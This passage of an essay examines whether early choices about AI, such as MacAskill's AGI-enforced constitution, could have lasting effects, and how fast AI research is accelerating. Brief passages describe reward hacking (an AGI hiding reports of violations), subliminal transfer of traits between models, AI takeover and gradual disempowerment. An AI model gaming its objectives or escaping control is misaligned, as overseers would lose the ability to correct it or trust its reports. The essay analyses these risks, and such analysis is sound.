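The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give choice a much larger role. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that people choose which technologies to develop and how to use them, and that those with the most power usually decide. In their view, workers are not guaranteed a share of the gains, because employers and inventors can use a technology to replace workers, or to make them more productive and create new tasks for them.

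Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, summarises Acemoglu's view that AI developers have focused too much on replacing workers. Acemoglu is particularly critical of "so-so" automation, which is good enough for employers to adopt but does little for productivity. For example, a firm that replaces its telephone staff with a mediocre chatbot might save on wages without serving customers any better. Harré also infers that early decisions about regulation and deployment could have a lasting effect on who benefits from AI.

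Aghion and colleagues' study of car patents offers some support, since companies did more research on clean vehicles when fuel prices rose. If inventors respond to fuel prices, they presumably also respond to the relative cost of workers and machines, which governments can change through taxes.

Sceptics can reply that firms which decline to automate will lose business to those that do, as Dafoe's mechanism implies. Dafoe also raises a practical difficulty in favouring one technological path over another. Anyone who tries has to identify two feasible paths, find one that the market isn't already pursuing, and predict where each will lead. Investors would pay a lot to be able to do even the first, and he thinks predicting the social consequences is extremely hard.

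In programming, the two directions can be hard to tell apart. Schieferdecker reports field experiments with 4,867 software developers in which those with an AI assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks on average. In a smaller trial, developers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time, though they believed they had been faster. In a separate survey, 82 percent of professional developers said they were spending less time writing code, and their work was shifting towards checking what the AI had written. The same kind of model can help a programmer, slow one down or take over most of the job, depending on how good it is and how the employer organises the work.

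This makes it harder to aim research at "helpful" AI, but supports the broader claim that people can choose how AI is used. Two firms with the same software can use it differently, and each can change course the following year. Those decisions become harder to reverse when a firm dismisses experienced staff or stops training new staff.

### Does trained behaviour carry over to later models?

Developers also choose how their models behave, including which requests they refuse. Such a choice could have lasting effects if each model passed its behaviour on to the next. A network trained from scratch doesn't automatically behave like the old one, because it doesn't start from the old weights. But the company can reuse its training examples, written principles and tests, and text produced by older models can end up in the new training data.

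Copying a model's behaviour on purpose works to some extent. The conversions that Tan and colleagues describe rely on it, since engineers train the altered model to give the same outputs as the original. Behaviour can also spread unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. But this generally worked only if both models had started from the same base model, and a new generation often starts from a different one.

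Trained behaviour can be fragile even within a single model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". If an early decision about behaviour lasts, it is therefore more likely because developers keep repeating it than because models inherit it. Developers can drop it whenever they train a new model, unless customers or regulators have come to depend on it.

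### Which of the four looks contingent?

The uses of AI look the most contingent, because people already use the same models for different purposes. They are also the easiest to revise, so there is less reason to think early choices about them have locked anything in. Other companies could easily have become the leaders, and here early success does seem to have lasting effects, as money and computing power become concentrated in a few places.

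The case that AI's methods were contingent is strong for details such as the transformer's exact design but weaker for neural networks in general, which succeeded despite decades of unsuitable hardware. Nobody has shown that a better method lost. Timing looks the least contingent of the four, to within a decade or so. A decade could still matter a great deal, because it could change which companies and governments were able to decide how people would use AI.

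## Could choices about advanced AI have effects that never fade?

Most early choices about AI have been fairly easy to revise. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that choices about more advanced systems may not be, and that some of their effects could last as long as civilisation does. Economists have never claimed such lasting effects for keyboards or railway gauges. The usual objection is that the effects of most actions fade, because later events undo them or would have produced the same result anyway.

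### How quickly effects wash out

The philosopher Christian Tarsney turned this objection into a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney considers someone who tries to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The effect ends if the world later leaves that state, as when a war destroys a civilisation that was saved from a pandemic. It also ends once the world would have reached that state anyway. For example, if humans had died out, another species might eventually have built a civilisation.

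Suppose events of either kind happen at a steady average rate of r per year. The chance that an effect lasts t years is then:

chance of lasting = e^(−rt)

If effects end at a constant rate of 1 percent a year, an effect has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumed that research to prevent human extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately very low figure. If people stay on Earth and civilisation produces 6 billion healthy years of life annually, each further year that the effect lasts is worth 0.00012 healthy years. The effect would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes.

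Space settlement makes the requirement much easier to meet. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of the distance travelled, so later years are worth far more. The effect then needs to last only about 7,400 years on average, which corresponds to a rate of 0.000135 a year. Time in the table is measured from a thousand years from now, as in Tarsney.

| Average rate of events that end the effect | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Value compared with the health programmes, if people settle space |
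|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | practically zero | about a millionth |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.005% | about 0.0003 times |
| 1 in 7,400 years | 26% | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 37% | about 3 times |
| 1 in a million years | 99% | about 47 million times |

Nobody knows the true rate at which such effects fade, even for extinction. Tarsney suspects that it is higher for changes to institutions and values, because later generations can undo them fairly easily or make the same changes themselves. For example, the European court might well have issued its 1963 and 1964 rulings a few years later anyway. The effect of a law about AI could likewise fade if most governments would have passed something similar within a decade.

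Uncertainty about the rate at which effects end makes very long-lasting effects more likely than they first appear. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent a year or one in a million a year. The average is about 0.5 percent, and at that rate an effect would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But the true chance is about 50 percent, because the effect will almost certainly last that long if the lower rate is correct.

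Tarsney found that this kind of uncertainty usually favours longtermism, even for someone who thinks stable futures are very unlikely. Suppose space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Preventing extinction is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. He is uneasy about decisions that depend on such small probabilities. Small probabilities can make an action worthwhile in expectation, but they give little reason to believe that its effects will last.

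### A constitution enforced by AI

MacAskill and others reply that the rate at which effects wash out could fall sharply. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument. Its definition of lock-in differs from the one economists use. In the paper, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run form before then and have much less reason afterwards.

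A feature that is locked in under this definition may still be easy to change, like a law that a ruler could repeal at any moment but is certain never to. It may also keep changing, as long as the range of its possible end states has narrowed. Sweden's left-hand traffic was locked in for drivers in the economists' sense but not in this one, because nobody in 1734 had much more reason than before to predict which side Swedes would use in the year 10,000.

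MacAskill summarises the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.

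The government also stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them. The AGIs that handle daily enforcement will keep learning, and their goals may shift as they do, so the government reloads the original AGI from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant.

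Guive Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that institutions change partly because people lose information whenever they write their intentions down, and partly because their successors often disagree with them. An AGI could preserve a much more detailed record of what its makers wanted, correct copying errors and outlive any human official. If its goals drifted, somebody could restore an earlier version.

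Keeping the information intact is probably the easiest part. Suppose there are ten copies of the constitution, each with a 10 percent chance of being lost in any century, and the survivors replace the lost ones. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10 billion. But a war, a shared software flaw, or an official with the authority to delete the copies could destroy them all at once. Extra copies protect the constitution much better against accidents than against people who want to get rid of it.

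Even without world domination, one country could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them. Each side would have to verify what the other's military and police AIs were designed to do. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

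MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence" to "lock-in". He uses it for effects that could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is expected to be.

Many people who accept the washing-out objection make an exception for extinction, but MacAskill argues that extinction is less special than they think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. If both chances were 50 percent and independent, there would be a 25 percent chance that no one replaced us. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so its long-term value depends partly on whether humans would do better than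 their replacements.

He makes a similar point about AIs taking control from humans. The AIs would probably go on to build their own civilisation, so anyone who says this would be worse in the long run is predicting the quality of a distant civilisation, which nobody can do according to the objection.

Besides AGI-run institutions, MacAskill describes three technologies that could give people more control over the future. The first is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep the same people in power indefinitely.

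People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with this power could make citizens sincerely support the regime, and so wouldn't need to watch for rebels. Even without a dictator, each generation might pass on its moral views so effectively that nobody would question them.

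The last of the three is self-modification. A religious believer might choose to make themselves incapable of doubt, and a party member might do the same to prove their loyalty. Some choices of this kind would remove any later motive to reverse them, such as a choice to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

MacAskill then lists developments that would remove outside causes of change. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but such surprises would end at technological maturity, when people have discovered nearly everything they can. Better forecasting would also help leaders avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters. If power became concentrated in one government or a small group, foreign rivals would no longer force it to adapt.

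Rivals could also stop mattering if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space. If nobody could conquer a settled star system, its first owners could keep it for as long as they liked, and even later sales and gifts would depend on who had owned what at the start. Launching small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to every galaxy within reach, might take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. The first allocation of star systems could therefore come soon after an intelligence explosion.

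Some of these seven mechanisms depend on the same ability. AGI-run institutions, designed successors and self-modification all require giving a mind precise and stable goals, and if that turns out to be impossible, all three fail. Longer human lives and the defence of star systems don't require it, so someone who doubts that AI can be controlled still has reason to consider them separately.

### A third of the variance

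MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. This means he thinks a good deal of what is now uncertain about the very long run will be settled by 2100. He expects most of the fall to come from something other than human extinction or AI takeover.

In a simple example, the future is equally likely to be excellent or worthless. The expected variance then falls by a third if this century's events have a one-in-three chance of settling the question completely, or if they are certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in either direction. The estimate could therefore be true even if nothing becomes strictly permanent this century.

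He presents the figure as his own view, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. It also doesn't indicate whether the likely outcome is good or bad, since variance falls just as much when a terrible outcome becomes likely as when a good one does.

### Lock-in escape velocity

People may not need permanent control at the start to end up with it. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He says a group that can keep extending its power this way has reached "lock-in escape velocity".

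The percentages below are illustrative and do not come from MacAskill. In each case, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody overthrows the arrangement in the first period.

| Periods | Chance of reversal stays at 10% | Chance halves each period | Chance is 10% divided by the period's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% survive | 90% survive | 90% survive |
| 5 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% | 74% |
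| 50 | 0.5% | 81% | 63% |
| Without end | 0% | about 81% | 0% |

If the risk of reversal is constant, the chance that an arrangement survives tends to zero, as in Tarsney's model. If the risk halves each period, the chances of reversal add up to only 20 percent over all of history, and an arrangement that gets through the first few periods will probably last for ever. In the final column the risk also keeps falling, but so slowly that the chances of reversal add up without limit. The chance of survival therefore still tends to zero, although it would take about 530 periods to fall below 50 percent.

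MacAskill's periods also get longer, which makes the requirement stricter. Ten periods that begin with 10 years and double each time cover 10,230 years. For the risk per period to halve while the period doubles, the risk per year has to fall by three-quarters each time, reaching about 4 in 100 million by the tenth period. Tarsney calls a rate of about 1 in 100 million extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to Earth. A government can't survive the extinction of the civilisation it governs, so any remaining risk of extinction limits how stable the government can become.

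The argument doesn't require an effect to be sure of lasting ten thousand years from the outset, though. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, where an influence survives long enough for later technology to extend it. His example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for over two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and then built AGI-run institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI. John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, predicted in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

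Many more rulers have held power for ten years and then failed to keep it for the next twenty. MacAskill lists some of them as evidence that people in power try to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars succeeded, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Mary I's attempt to restore Catholicism in England lasted only until Elizabeth I succeeded her, and foreign armies ended the rule of both Hitler and Pol Pot. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their beliefs, and also that most attempts fail. However, MacAskill thinks technology could remove some causes of failure, including death and foreign armies.

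### Can an AI keep the same goals?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but in practice people keep changing it, and it tends to decay. Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would be a separate part that stays fixed while the rest of the system learns.

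The proposal to reload an original copy partly answers this problem, since a stored file doesn't change. But the original would know nothing about the world it was reloaded into. It would have to learn a great deal before it could judge whether a new technology violated the constitution, and that learning might change its goals. Even Madison and Hamilton could not have settled every question about the US Constitution, since in 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank.

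Technological maturity would reduce the problem, because an AGI that had already seen most of what could happen would have less to learn. Until then, the government has to choose between an enforcer that understands the world less and less and one that keeps learning but might drift.

Giving the AGI the right goal in the first place is a separate problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that the harder developers push an AI to maximise one value, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes that raise the measured score without giving people what they want. This is called reward hacking. For instance, an AGI trained to minimise recorded violations of a constitution might prevent people from reporting them. The warning applies most directly to a single measurable target, so it may apply less directly to the constitution MacAskill describes, which could be very complex.

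Current alignment methods would not be good enough for a permanent constitution, which would need an AGI to behave as intended in situations nobody had foreseen. Jack Lindsey remarked, of models in use in late 2026, that alignment training often generalises poorly. Better methods may come, possibly with the help of AI. But failure could also have lasting effects, because an AGI with slightly wrong goals, enough power and many copies could preserve the mistake as reliably as it would have preserved the intended rules.

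### Would rivals allow it?

Assadi asks whether anyone will be able to choose the long-term future. He describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone having decided that humanity should.

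Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future, and he finds it hard to see what else could. The chance of such a future is then at least the chance that all three are missing. If each had a 50 percent chance of being missing, given that the ones before it were missing, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5 percent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular number, but wants to show how many confident predictions someone would have to make to dismiss the possibility.

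Competition could weaken even a very durable institution. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought each other indefinitely. Natural selection might continue among them, and some might choose to create successors unlike themselves. Hanson also finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for ages would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That would count against the claim that effects could last forever, but hardly against the claim that they could last for most of civilisation's lifetime.

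MacAskill's main reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, leaving no serious rivals. Hanson has long been sceptical that AI progress will be so sudden. If progress is slower and no single power dominates, the case for permanence has to rely on enforceable treaties or on defenders having an advantage over attackers. MacAskill concedes that past defensive advantages were temporary, since attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. Tokugawa Japan likewise lost the protection of the sea.

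Competition might also produce a permanent result. Assadi points out that if technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices could remain dominant indefinitely. Hanson similarly distinguishes a power that imposes its values from a contest in which the fittest values spread. But if the same practices would win whatever people did today, the result would be permanent without being path dependent, as in Arthur's model when all the adopters are alike. Present choices would have lasting effects only if several stable results were possible and early events influenced which one emerged.

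### Would the people in power want permanence?

MacAskill thinks many people in power would keep it indefinitely if they could. Power is useful for almost any goal, and somebody who has kept it for ten years has much the same reasons to keep it for another ten. People with good intentions may feel this as strongly as tyrants do, since giving up control means risking that a fascist government will one day take over. If people lived longer, today's leaders would also have a selfish reason to keep power, because they could expect to enjoy the benefits themselves.

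*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* is more optimistic about restraint, arguing that people could avoid much of the danger by first getting through the period of acute risk and then refusing to rush into lasting decisions. Someone in control could do this, and MacAskill accepts that even a dictator might hand back power or reflect for a long time. But he thinks that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic, and that they need never listen to anyone who disagrees with them. The advice also requires every later holder of power to follow it, since any one of them could rush into a lasting decision.

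Protecting the future from lock-in might require a powerful authority. In his 2022 book, MacAskill suggested that humanity could spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible, and that some institutions might have to be locked in to prevent worse kinds of lock-in. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to limit competition for that long could become the permanent ruler MacAskill fears. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's view that society is malleable now and will become rigid later. It also objects that his movement is claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent, an objection that becomes more serious if lasting choices are possible.

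Advanced AI could also have permanent effects without anyone wanting to rule for ever. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that it could let a country make a threat it cannot withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if doing so would harm the country itself. Leaders might want such a commitment for the next five years, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat that nobody can cancel. Unless they built in an end date, it would bind their successors too.

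## Will the decisive choices about AI fall within a short period?

Leaders could bind their successors in an afternoon by switching on a system that nobody can later switch off, or they could drift into doing so over several decades. Only the first would be a critical juncture, because the period in which choices matter has to be short compared with what follows. Most people who expect a short period think an intelligence explosion will cause it.

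### How an intelligence explosion would crowd decisions together

AI research needs people to come up with ideas and computers to test them. As AI takes over more of the work, better systems should arrive sooner and then help build their successors. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

The table gives three illustrative cases in which AI has already doubled the pace of progress. The right-hand column shows the time needed for progress that would once have taken ten years.

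| What happens to the pace next | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| It doubles again at the end of each calendar year | 2.5 years |
| It doubles again after each old year's worth of progress | just under 1 year |

In the last case, the first year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The total never reaches twelve months, however much progress is added. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses this hyperbolic growth as a possible result of AI improving itself. It points out that shortages and other frictions usually slow such growth in the real world long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

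MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face decisions about new weapons, the ownership of space and the rights of digital minds in quick succession, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse. Sweden took a little over four years to prepare for driving on the right after Parliament voted for it. At ten times the pace, it would have had about five months. Elections, trials and treaty negotiations don't get faster just because research does, so whoever was in office at the time might make most of the important decisions.

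### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

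Doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued from 27 hours, AI would reach tasks that take a person a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in around 22 months.

That extrapolation calls for caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

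A larger problem is that AI is improving fastest at work a computer can check, since developers can train models on it by rewarding correct answers. Good judgment about which research direction to take is harder to reward. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

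The companies' internal figures are lower too. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

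If real research tasks followed the same trend from a lower starting point, gaps of that size would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A growing delay would be much stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion than a fixed one.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

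The best evidence that AI is accelerating AI research comes from one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

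METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
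| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check the test scores more easily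 than the claim that AI caused the improvement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through extra computing power and through better methods. If the two contributed equally before and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour:

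rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, since the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra says that if that boost keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts much of this and thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better models must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must produce results without a matching increase in experiments, and those results must improve the models enough to repeat the cycle. METR's findings are evidence against the view that a shortage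 of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but a shortage could still matter later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, which is closer to the first row of the earlier table than to the last.

Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to begin with the release of reasoning models in 2024, though progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check. These models came from a change in training methods, and a new method can raise the rate of progress once without starting a feedback loop.

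### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

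Yet in an interview published in late November, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) presents this as his explanation for Gemini's recovery, three months after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might have to help more each year just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something much weaker than a self-sustaining loop, and he had a commercial reason to make the recovery sound impressive. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it rests on measurements.

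OpenAI also distinguishes helping researchers from speeding up research as a whole. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

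OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. If the same is true at Anthropic, the large increase in labour that Cotra describes may come mostly from carrying out ideas faster rather than from having better ideas.

METR's assessment has nevertheless led many people to expect full automation sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a doubled pace to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project seems to be that progress will keep accelerating, and thinks either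 outcome is still possible.

Todd's extrapolation relies on data from the same company that METR studied, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's assessment. Together, the two make it reasonable to plan for most AI research becoming automated within a few years, but it is still uncertain whether that would compress ten years of progress into five years or one.

### Why adoption could still take decades

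Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, expect it to change society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the time people and organisations take to adopt them. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

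Narayanan and Kapoor take their main precedent, electricity, from Paul David, the economist who wrote about QWERTY. For decades, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes, and safety rules to slow its adoption further in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill someone.

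If they are right, hospitals, schools and courts will make most decisions about using AI one at a time over many years, and can learn from one another's mistakes. This is a strong argument against a short decisive period in those institutions, but it applies less well to AI research. AI companies already have the computers, staff and motive to use a new model on the day it is ready, and they need no regulator's permission to let it write code. The same may be true of some armies and intelligence agencies. A few organisations could therefore gain a great deal of power while most of the economy was still deciding how to use earlier models.

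METR's latest results have not changed Kapoor's view of open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more creative tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models did badly on them. But the time horizon was about an hour shortly before the essay appeared, and it is now 27 hours. The essay's argument now depends much more on slow adoption than on any weakness in the models.

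### Losing control without a decisive moment

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people will keep control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want.

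Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human analysts may fall behind its rivals. The losses of human influence would also reinforce one another. For example, people with less economic power would find it harder to influence politics and pass laws protecting their economic role. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process even if nearly everyone wanted to.

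This resembles Arthur's example in which identical adopters all choose the worse technology, since no single choice stands out as the cause.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI add up until society collapses. He thinks both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, protests, new political movements and regulation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

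Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, possibly before any great technical breakthrough, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and worker protections. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect superintelligence. For example, if enough voters believed that superintelligence was two years away, they might elect a government that banned it, whether or not the forecast was correct.

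This is a good reason not to date a critical juncture by test scores alone. But Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist new machines than that resistance works. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer, since an automated police force would make revolt harder, and strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers. Resistance is most likely to succeed while institutions still depend on people, but the losses that would provoke it may not be severe by then. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

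### Are we living at the hinge of history?

Some philosophers have asked this question about much longer periods. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. A few centuries is short compared with the millions of years that might follow, but very long compared with an intelligence explosion. So Parfit could be right even if no particular decade is decisive.

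MacAskill disputed the idea in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, several years before his work on persistent path dependence. He took it to mean that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, where influence is roughly how much good someone can do by using resources directly instead of saving them for later. His main argument starts from the low prior probability that we are among the very few people with the most influence, since nearly everyone who ever lives will live in the future if humanity survives for a long time.

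Suppose that 100 trillion people will ever live and the hypothesis concerns the 10 billion most influential. The starting probability is then 1 in 10,000. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise the probability to only about 9 percent, and reaching 50 percent would take evidence ten times stronger. MacAskill doubted that arguments about the importance of the present were reliable enough to provide such strong evidence. He added that people have become better informed over time, so later generations will probably know better how to use whatever influence they have.

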